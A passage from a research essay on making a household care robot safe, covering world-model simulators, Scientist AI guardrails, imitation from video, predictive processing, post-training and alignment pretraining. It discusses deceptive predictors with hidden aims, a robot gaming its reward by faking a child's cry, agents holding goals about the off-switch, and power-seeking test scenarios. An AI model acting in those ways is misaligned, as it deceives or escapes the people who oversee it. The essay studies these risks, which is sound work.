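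Developers could start the model with video of a nurse walking towards the bed, and it would continue the scene with the nurse behaving plausibly. The resulting video would show the transfer from the outside but would not provide commands for the robot's arms. Developers could also combine the two kinds of model, with the language model writing the plan, a policy turning it into commands, and the world model predicting what the commands do. They would then have to ask again whose plan the language model is predicting.

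A video model can also infer the wrong source of its input. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model conditioned on video with small violations of physics may infer that the video is from an animated film. If the developers paste a badly drawn bed into the starting image, the model may continue the scene as a cartoon, in which people get up unhurt after a fall.

A simulator also should not treat a developer's commands as evidence about the scene. A language model continuing a story about a slow waiter can reasonably infer that his cup is full. But if a simulator inferred a full cup from a developer's test command to move slowly, it would repeat the earlier mistake about slow movements and spills.

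### Testing robots inside a video model

Robotics researchers already use predictive models as test environments. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator made by fine-tuning Veo 2, a Google DeepMind model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots. The simulator takes the current view and a series of future robot poses, and generates the matching video for four cameras at once. The policy being tested receives this video and outputs its next movements, which the simulator uses to generate more video. Each trial lasts eight seconds, and a person then judges whether the robot succeeded.

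The researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in the simulator on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

To measure errors in ranking, they used a score called the mean maximum rank violation. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Then

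$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert \, w_{ij}.$$

Suppose three policies actually succeed 80, 60 and 50 percent of the time, and the simulator predicts 50, 30 and 35 percent. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their actual rates differ by 10 points, so the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. A simulator can therefore score well even when all its predicted success rates are badly wrong.

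Choromanski and colleagues also tested their best policy in altered scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the correlation is based on only a handful of conditions for a single policy. When they compared five versions of the policy, the predictions were less informative for new objects, because every version did badly with them. The videos also showed one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead.

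The same method can be used to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The researchers generated a set of scenes with matching instructions, then used a language model to keep only those that contained a hazard and some ambiguity. In one, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot did the same things. They don't report how often the simulator missed a danger that a real trial would have revealed, which is the most important figure for a safety test.

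One reason to expect such misses is that the simulator has difficulty with contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere. Another is that Veo's developers filtered unsafe content out of its pretraining data, which might leave it with few examples of people getting hurt. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic pictures can hide mistakes about causes and physics. They add that the less independent a world model is of the system being tested, the less a test in it can reveal. If the household robot's planner chose a route because its world model forecast no collision, testing the route in the same model would produce the same forecast.

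Interactive video models could provide many more test scenes. Genie, a predecessor of Genie 3, learned from video without action labels to generate environments that respond to a user's actions. It had to infer the actions in the video from changes between frames. Developers would still have to match those inferred actions to a robot's motor commands before testing the robot in such an environment.

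### How errors build up

An eight-second test says little about a one-minute transfer from bed to chair, because the simulator feeds each prediction into the next. If every step is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the whole run is right with probability $p^H$:

| Reliability per step | After 8 steps | After 60 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 55% | 37% |
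| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99% |

A model that makes one prediction a second, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, gets about nine out of ten eight-second tests entirely right, but only about half of the one-minute transfers.

Real errors are seldom independent. A small mistake can take the model into a situation unlike anything in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely, so the run goes wrong sooner than the table predicts. Errors can also cluster in certain scenes. Suppose the model never fails in 90 percent of scenes and fails 10 percent of the time per step in the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 99 percent at the start, but 90 percent of runs are right after 100 steps, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. If the remaining scenes were the ones with a person in them, though, nearly every run involving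 a person would go wrong.

A planner can limit the buildup of prediction errors by replanning after every action, as V-JEPA 2's robot arm did. A simulated test of a whole transfer can't correct its errors this way, because it receives no real observations after the first frame.

### Scientist AI, a predictor that never gets goals

The household-robot proposal adds goals to the predictor after an audit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues would never give the predictor goals. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent must have intelligence, goals and means of affecting the world to be dangerous. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, omits the goals and restricts the means.

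Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed case for using a world model as a simulator. A base model continues text as its author would, which they want to avoid. Before training, a program would rewrite "this drug is safe" as "this company wrote that the drug is safe". "The drug is safe" becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the predictor must consider it as one possible explanation of what the company wrote. The predictor can then learn from text written by liars and ambitious people without imitating them. A user could ask whether the drug is safe, as well as what the company would say about it.

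The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may ask it about the consequences of using its answers, but may never reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of those consequences. This is also meant to remove any incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. If a task requires planning, separate code that people can inspect does the planning, and the predictor serves as a guardrail. For a harm $H$ that people have specified, the guardrail compares the predicted risk with and without an action:

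$$\Delta = \ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{act})}{1 - Q(H \mid \text{act})} - \ln\frac{Q(H \mid \text{refrain})}{1 - Q(H \mid \text{refrain})}.$$

If a movement raises the predicted risk of a fall from 1 to 2 percent, $\Delta$ is about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the movement. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an agent that proposes to install a software patch and recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

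Blocking an action protects people only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that when it isn't, an agent would need a cautious action to fall back on. A robot that stops with the frail man halfway between the bed and the chair may cause the fall that stopping was meant to prevent, so its developers would need to design a safe way to lower him.

The central safety result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of $H$ above an agreed level even with the guardrail in place:

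$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, taken over all levels of loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound follows by simple algebra once such a $C$ exists, so the dispute is over whether $R$ and $C$ are small.

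Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because a serious harm would require many false assurances that all fit together. If a plan needed 20 wrong judgements and each independently had a one in ten chance of occurring, the probability would be $10^{-20}$. But one hidden aim could produce all 20, and if one predictor in 1,000 had that aim, $R$ would be about one in 1,000. Hubinger has a similar worry, that the simplest network that performs well might be deceptive. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards such coordination and that accurate prediction penalises it, but they concede that dangerous predictors might be much more common if their errors barely affect the loss. They suggest testing predictors with similar losses to see whether anything the training process responds to, such as the gradients, can pick out a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ones. A strong result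 would mean that $C$ could be large.

Another objection is that a predictor may contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design requires it to state the intermediate claims behind an answer and give each a probability, so that people can check the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues accept that this can't expose information that the network never expresses in words. They also leave out misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The safety of those agents matters because an agent able to do original research would still have to pursue goals, and Scientist AI moves that pursuit into the surrounding code without showing that the code is safe. The program that would rewrite the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

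Even so, the proposal explains most clearly how a predictor could be useful without acquiring goals, and parts of it suit the household robot. The robot's data need less rewriting than web text, because a touch reading records an event, while a sentence on a web page usually records somebody's claim. But the guardrail has to calculate the probability that the man falls, and the robot's model predicts only images and pressures. Before the guardrail could block anything, the developers would need a reliable way to recognise a fall in those predictions, including kinds of fall absent from the training data.

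## Why predicting behaviour does not produce behaviour in a sensorimotor agent

A base language model writes a therapist's handover note by predicting one, but the household robot's world model can predict, frame by frame, how a nurse helps the frail man into his chair while the robot's own arms stay still. Byrnes thinks this difference explains much of the good behaviour of today's language models, and he expects later kinds of AI to lack that advantage.

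### From the next word to the next movement

In *Foom & Doom 2*, he begins by asking why an AI that does something skilful produced that output and no other. There must be some explanation, because random output almost never adds up to a competent plan. For a current language model, he thinks the explanation is nearly always that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, it would be that the output is part of a plan the system wants to carry out, and that desire would come from its rewards.

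He gives numbers, which he admits are invented, for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might write the correct proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 30 percent. The total increase is about 164 doublings. Pretraining supplies 156 of them, although a user would mostly notice the other eight.

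Pretraining can do this because a language model's predictions and its outputs are the same kind of thing. The output is simply a token drawn from the prediction:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t}).$$

Training a language model to better predict what people write also makes its output more like what people write. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, to remind readers how strange it is.

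The robot's world model predicts camera images and touch readings, but the robot acts by sending commands to its motors. A predicted image of a hand under the man's elbow contains no such command. To find one, the robot would have to search for the action whose forecast comes closest to a wanted image $o^*$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert \hat f(o_t, a) - o^* \rVert.$$

V-JEPA 2's planner did roughly this by comparing internal representations of images, and people supplied $o^*$ as a photograph. So with a good enough world model, engineers can recover the missing command, but they still have to supply the reason for wanting that image.

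Byrnes says the same of people. Someone watching a skateboarder predicts sights and sounds, but to ride a skateboard they would have to send commands to their own legs. People often imitate each other, but he says they do it because they want to, perhaps unconsciously, and that this desire always traces back to reward. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. A base model has no such preference and will continue either person's text.

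### The ice-cream queue

Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns something about Ahmed's goals and beliefs, and also that people who stand in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These are all facts about the world, and they give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream.

Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want and fear so they can kill them. Byrnes compares watching Ahmed to watching water run over a cliff, which teaches a person about water without making them want to jump.

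Most people find such detachment hard to imagine because they have innate social drives. When they see Ahmed, they may feel sorry for him or decide that the queue is for losers, so they judge what to do as they take in the facts. Byrnes thinks this leads them to see an observer without social drives as a strange exception rather than the default for a learning system.

The household robot's world model might learn that a child's cry upstairs brings a parent out of the kitchen within ten seconds. Learning this does not make the robot want to comfort the child. If its developers later reward it when the kitchen is empty, it might learn to play a recording of a cry to make the parent leave.

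People usually infer kind motives from kind behaviour, and Byrnes thinks they can mostly do the same with a language model, because it imitates text by people whose kindness was rarely faked. He would not infer the same about a brain-like AGI unless its developers had designed a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself, which nobody yet knows how to do. He accepts that language models imitate people imperfectly. Much of their training text is fiction, and in unfamiliar situations they sometimes behave as no person would.

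The argument applies to a model that predicts observations and takes motor commands only as inputs. If developers also train a network to predict the commands, its predictions can drive the motors directly, just as a language model's predictions become text. Robotics researchers do this in several ways:

| Method | What connects observation to movement | What could carry over from people |
|---|---|---|
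| Copying remote-controlled demonstrations | The operator's recorded commands | The operator's habits in the demonstrated tasks |
| Labelling video with inferred actions | A smaller set of recordings that include the real actions | The habits of the people in the videos, including their usual aims |
| Learning latent actions from video | A learned code for each change on screen, and some examples that match codes to commands | The choices of whoever the policy copies, if they show on screen |
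| Vision-language-action robots | Robot demonstrations | Skills from human video, and possibly attitudes from text |

### Copying an operator's commands

In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a person drives the robot's arms by remote control while the robot records its camera images and the commands. A network then learns to predict the next command from the images so far, and the robot carries out each predicted command. This training needs no reward, and the robot imitates without having imitation as a goal, just as a base model does.

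The robot can pick up an operator's considerate habits in this way. If operators slow down whenever a toddler is near, the robot will tend to slow down too. But it learns only the habits that show in the commands. Commands recorded while an operator loads dishwashers give almost no evidence of what the operator would do if the frail man fell, whereas a language model's training text includes many descriptions of people helping someone who has fallen.

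Copying an operator can also give the robot the operator's aims, just as predicting a planner's logged commands can give it the planner's. Developers who want to audit the robot before it has any goals would therefore have to wait until the audit is over to use copying as a source of good conduct.

### Working out the actions in a video

Far more video exists than recordings of commands, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the missing actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse. They then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers which action a player took at a given moment. It identified keypresses with 90.6 percent accuracy on unseen recordings, and the researchers used it to label about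 70,000 hours of internet video.

Inferring an action is easier for an inverse-dynamics model than predicting it is for a network that plays the game, because the inverse-dynamics model's input includes the frames that follow the action. If a character is on the ground in one frame and in the air a few frames later, the player pressed the jump key. To predict the jump beforehand, a network would have to infer what the player intended. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, inferring actions took about a hundredth as much data as predicting them. They also estimated that as little as 100 hours of recorded play might have been enough to train the inverse-dynamics model, and Dreamer 4 later learned the effects of mouse and keyboard from a sample of the same size.

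They then trained a second network, the policy, on the labelled video. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T).$$

The policy receives only the frames up to time $t$, while the inverse-dynamics model that supplies its target receives the whole clip. The loss has the same form as a language model's, with actions in place of tokens.

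The policy learned from video alone to collect logs and turn them into planks. To collect one log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, which an agent pressing it at random would manage about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. The policy also occasionally built a crafting table, about 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. An untrained network earned almost no reward from reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a policy pretrained on video and then trained further on beginners' videos, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

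Baker and colleagues draw much the same distinction as Byrnes. They write that ordinary video prediction would yield only useful representations, whereas their method learns to act during pretraining. A policy can therefore learn behaviour from video once a network has labelled the actions. It helped that the policy and the people in the videos both played with a mouse and keyboard, and so had in effect the same body.

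Motives are harder to assess. The policy hunted animals and raided villages as players do, and the researchers warned that later systems could copy inappropriate behaviour in the same way. They evaluated the policy mainly by counting items, but counting logs can't show whether it chopped trees out of habit or because it wanted to build a house. The policy also didn't follow requests, although it responded weakly to captions in early experiments. The thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes such a policy as generic and undirected and notes that it sees only the last 6.4 seconds of play. An agent with such a short memory can hardly pursue a plan that takes a player all afternoon, although it can repeat the movements that such plans usually involve.

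### Actions without names

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the full version of Genie, an interactive video model, on 30,000 hours of platform-game video without any recorded actions. One network looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and describes the change with one of eight codes, called latent actions. A second network reconstructs the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because a code can carry at most three bits of information, the first network learns to use it for the most important change on the screen, which in a platform game is usually the character's movement.

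Because the codes don't correspond to known buttons, a user has to try each one to see what it does, but each code's effect stays consistent from scene to scene. A version trained on videos of robot arms, with the recorded commands removed, learned codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

Genie's world model still does nothing by itself, because someone has to choose the codes. To get behaviour, Bruce and colleagues used the code-finding network to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. They trained a policy to predict the expert's next code, then used a small set of the expert's real actions to work out which button each code stood for. With as few as 200 such examples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout, so connecting codes to real controls can take very little labelled data.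 The policy acted because it was trained to copy the expert, and anything the expert did for reasons that don't show on screen was lost.

Finding the right codes in a home would be much harder. The biggest change between two frames may come from someone walking past or from the camera turning, and a code that described those changes would be useless for moving an arm. Controlling the robot's 14 joints also requires far more precise instructions than a choice among eight codes.

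### Robots that take instructions

Robots built since 2023 increasingly use vision-language-action models. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) explains that these start from a model trained on images and text, then learn to produce robot actions from camera images and a person's instructions. Some produce the actions as tokens. In others, the language part passes an intermediate result to a second network that generates continuous movements. The model gets its aim from the instruction and learns to control the motors from recorded robot actions.

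These models need a lot of robot data, so researchers would like to use videos of people. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes the obstacle much as Byrnes does, saying that human videos "are not 'action data' for robots". The videos contain no commands a robot could execute and no record of what the person felt in their joints, and a human arm moves differently from a robot's.

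One way around this is more varied pretraining. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), training on human data alongside robot data improved a robot's performance only after pretraining had covered enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. The human data then nearly doubled performance in situations that the robot data had not shown. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned similar internal representations for people and robots doing the same thing. A robot can therefore learn new behaviour from watching people, provided it has already learned how to act from many robot recordings.

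Another way is to match movements by description. *SALA* (2026) relates clips of people to clips of robots through short descriptions of each basic action, so that similar actions get similar codes even when nobody has filmed the same task twice. Other methods it lists use either labels for human hand movements or pairs of demonstrations in which a person and a robot do the same task. Such descriptions work well for transferring skills but convey little about motives, because "hands the man a pill" fits a careful nurse and a poisoner equally well.

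These models are more likely to acquire human-like motives from the text they were first trained on. A model trained on text about considerate carers may draw on it when someone asks the robot to help a man up, much as a base model simulates a character, and developers might strengthen that character in later training. But the model learns its movements from robot recordings, which may include no cases where being considerate changed how the arms moved. The robot could then describe considerate behaviour well without moving considerately.

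### Acting so that predictions come true

Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, connects prediction to movement without any copying. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and reduces the errors by changing either the prediction or the input. Changing the input is called active inference. To lift a cup, the brain predicts how the arm will feel once the cup is lifted, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct.

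A toy version shows how this works. Let $o(a)$ be the position of the robot's hand after action $a$, $\mu$ its current estimate of that position, and $m$ the position it expects in advance. The agent adjusts both $\mu$ and $a$ to reduce

$$F(\mu, a) = \frac{(o(a) - \mu)^2}{2\sigma_o^2} + \frac{(\mu - m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}.$$

Suppose the hand is at 0, the agent expects it at 30 centimetres, and the two variances are equal. If someone clamps the arm, the agent can do no better than an estimate of 15, halfway between what it senses and what it expected. If the arm is free, $F$ falls to zero only when the hand reaches 30, so the expectation works as a goal.

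William Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, uses this theory to make an optimistic argument. He expects any future general AI to have a predictive-processing design, whether because developers choose it, because it is the easiest to build, or because no other design can be generally intelligent. He argues that such an AI would come to share human moral motivations, such as valuing people for their own sake, whatever motivations it started with. He reasons that the agent would learn from human behaviour and act to make its predictions correct. Since people mostly behave decently and almost never try to take over the world, the agent would mostly behave decently too.

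Research on people gives the idea some support. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020) ask why someone may feel obliged to do what others expect even when her reputation is not at stake. Their model assumes that the brain predicts its input and that prediction errors use energy. By behaving as others expect, she keeps their behaviour predictable and saves some of that energy. This explains conformity, which leads to decent behaviour only where the people nearby expect it. The energy saved also gives her an incentive to conform, and engineers would have to give a robot an equivalent one.

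One critic of Ratoff accepts that an agent that simply reproduced human behaviour would probably be safe, but thinks nobody would bother to build it, because people want a superintelligence to do what people can't. That seems too strong for the household robot, which would be valuable if it reliably did what a good carer does, even without superhuman ability.

The critic's other objection is more serious. Predictive processing describes how an agent reduces errors, but leaves open what the agent compares its observations with. If it compares them with a forecast learned from human behaviour, it will act like a person. If it compares them with a state that its developers have chosen, it will pursue that state, whatever it is. In the toy version, $m$ could be the position of the man's elbow or of the off-switch. Any utility function $U$ over states $s$ can be written as an expectation, so long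 as the total stays finite:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{U(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{U(s')}}.$$

An agent that acts to reach the states it expects under this $P$ will prefer states with high utility, so calling the goal a prediction does not limit what the goal can be.

Ratoff's claim that the agent's initial motives wouldn't matter also conflicts with how expectations become goals. Watching people can change an expectation that the agent revises easily, but an expectation that works as a lasting goal has to persist despite contrary evidence, so watching people will hardly change it. An agent that started out firmly expecting to control the house could watch decent people for years and become very good at predicting them while keeping that goal.

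An expectation can also be about someone else's behaviour. When the household robot watches a nurse help the man up, it learns to expect nurses to help. To move its own arms, it would need to expect the corresponding sensations in its own joints. A child may make that step by regarding other people as similar to itself. A robot with two grippers and a wheeled base has much less reason to, unless its developers train it on recordings that connect people's actions to its own movements, and that training brings back the methods in the table.

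Even if an agent did treat human behaviour as a forecast of its own, it would inherit harmful patterns as well as decent ones. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a person who strongly expects failure and suffering and therefore acts in ways that bring them about, because this keeps the prediction error low. Similarly, the robot would expect the frail man to fall and then lift him in a way that makes him fall. In the design assumed by the household-robot proposal, the world model can forecast a fall without any pressure to cause one, and the value function can assign the fall a low value.

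### When an agent takes its own actions as evidence

Even if developers solve the problem of commands and the robot can copy what people do, it may still draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A network trained on many recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the network then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats its own pick as it would the expert's, and becomes certain that it will find the prize.

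The same thing happens with a less reliable expert. Let a prize be behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and let a demonstrator who knows where it is choose the correct door 90 percent of the time. When an observer sees the demonstrator choose left, the probability that the prize is on the left becomes

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{chose left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

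Suppose a learner picks left by tossing a coin and then applies this formula to its own choice. Its confidence rises from 50 to 90 percent, although it has learned nothing. If it chooses again before any door has opened, by predicting the demonstrator's next choice, it picks left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second left choice raises its confidence to almost 99 percent.

The mistake is to treat an intervention as an observation. The demonstrator's choice depended on where the prize was, so it carries information about the prize. The learner's choice depended on a coin. Statisticians mark the difference by writing $do(\text{left})$ for a choice that someone imposes from outside:

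$$P(\text{prize left} \mid do(\text{left})) = P(\text{prize left}) = 0.5.$$

An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, such as what it finds behind the door, but not from the fact that it chose them.

Feedback does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert, who knew the best arm, pulled it 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent. In two of the three 20-pull runs they show for a learner that treated its own pulls as evidence, the learner settled mostly on a wrong arm. In the three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best one.

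The learner could ignore so many losses because pulling an arm raised its confidence in that arm more than losing lowered it. Each pull multiplied the odds that the arm was best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Each loss multiplied those odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so a pull that lost still doubled them.

Language models can make the same mistake, because their own words become part of the text they continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, hears from the customer that it has tacos, and soon returns to cheeseburgers because it treats its earlier statement as information about the menu. The same process may also help a base model keep a character consistent. If its first sentence happens to sound kind, the model treats that as evidence that the author is kind and continues accordingly. But this means that a chance choice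 of words can settle which character appears.

For the household robot, the hidden fact might be which of the man's knees is weak. Nurses read this in his notes and usually stand on the weaker side. A robot that has copied them without seeing the notes might go to his left by chance and then act as though his left knee were the weak one.

Giving the world model the robot's commands as inputs does not solve this if all the recordings come from people who knew the answer. In recordings of the two doors, the demonstrator finds the prize 90 percent of the time, whichever door they open. A world model trained on these recordings will forecast a 90 percent chance for whichever door the robot considers, although the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Recordings of actions chosen at random would correct the forecasts, as with the operators who carried full cups slowly, but acting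 at random would be unsafe in some tasks, such as choosing the side from which to lift a frail man.

Ortega and colleagues propose a safer way to train the policy, which they call counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what they would have done at that point. The learner's loss depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's answer, and the exercise continues from the action the learner took. Because the learner's own actions were never a reliable sign of the hidden fact during training, it learns not to treat them as evidence of that fact. A nurse could train the robot this way using a dummy or a simulation.

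The method needs an expert who can respond to the learner's choices. If the learner picks the left door and the recorded expert picked the right, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the left door may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. More recordings of the same kind don't help, and Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021. They add that the error becomes negligible when the agent's observations already reveal what the expert knew. It would be enough for the robot's cameras to see a brace on the man's knee, or for the robot to have the notes that the nurses read.

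## Shaping values after the world model is trained

Being able to predict how a nurse helps a frail man into his chair doesn't make a household robot inclined to help him, so its developers have to give it that inclination. Language-model developers do something similar in post-training, which produces a great deal of good behaviour with comparatively little computing. Whether robot developers can expect similar results depends on why post-training works so efficiently for language models.

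### Why a little post-training goes far

Reinforcement learning in post-training often combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the model that the stage started with. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the new model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

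Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The model that does best on this objective is a reweighted copy of the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a carer asks how to get the frail man out of bed, and one in a hundred of the model's replies begins by telling her to check whether he is dizzy. These careful replies get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a careful reply by $e^5$, about 148, which raises the share of careful replies from 1 to 60 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share rises above 99 percent. A reply that started with probability $10^{-50}$ would still be practically impossible,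 and the model would never produce it in training, so it would never get the reward.

The penalty for making a behaviour certain is at least $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its probability in the starting model. That is 4.6 for the careful reply and 115 for Byrnes's hypothetical example of an untrained network writing a difficult proof. The penalty is therefore small when post-training only has to increase the frequency of a behaviour the model already produces occasionally.

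A goal-free world model has no stock of behaviour to select from. It gives probabilities for what a robot's cameras will record, not for what its arms should do. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model, by contrast, as a single network that is both policy and world model. A robot's developers have to build or train a policy or a planner before they can select among behaviours.

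### Dispositions in a base model

Selection also works better if the starting model already tends toward the desired behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people write about AI shapes how a base model expects an AI assistant to behave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

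The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option always offered something useful for many aims, such as resources or survival. For 2,671 of the questions, the invented documents had covered similar situations; the other 1,503 had no matching documents. The figures show how often each model chose the bad option:

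| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50 percent. So would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers averaged over both answer orders. The 45 percent may therefore reflect a lack of preference between the answers more than a preference for the bad one. Guessing can't explain the 9 percent, or the 6 percent on questions without matching documents. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents showed an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any such choices.

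The effect outlasted post-training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then direct preference optimisation, which trains towards the objective above using pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one. One explanation the researchers consider is that post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model has learned to represent clearly.

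The good examples could be added late in training. Inserting 500 million tokens of them in the final 1 percent of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples ran throughout. Those tokens were less than a thousandth of all the tokens the model had seen. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

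These are small models answering single questions, and each mixture had only one training run. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than the power-seeking that the questions tested, so examples about power-seeking might have closed more of the gap. Still, the result undermines the view that a base model is neutral. Before post-training, the network already has a rough representation of what an AI assistant is like, and post-training starts from that representation.

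The same 1 percent would have less effect on the household robot. Adding videos of considerate robots to the world model's training data would help it predict such robots more accurately, but would not make the household robot considerate. The videos could still help by giving the model a clearer concept of considerate handling, which developers could later attach value to.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

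A model that shifts this easily can also shift in ways its developers don't want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues note that later work also found it in realistic post-training.

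Selection among characters would explain why training a model on flawed code also changes its advice on other subjects. Suppose a model gives 99 percent of its weight to a well-meaning assistant and 1 percent to a malicious one, and that the well-meaning assistant hides a flaw in its code one time in a hundred while the malicious one does so half the time. If training worked like ideal inference, each flawed example would multiply the odds of the malicious character by 50. After two examples, the odds would be 2,500 to 99 in favor of the malicious character, or about 96 percent. The model would then give advice on medicine or money as that character would. Real networks don't follow ideal inference exactly, and this simple account leaves out the possibility that training changes only a particular skill.

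The account also fits one of the remedies. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behaviour, such as a request for flawed code. A well-meaning assistant might comply with that request, so the examples are little evidence of the assistant's character. By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI gave a model no protection against emergent misalignment.

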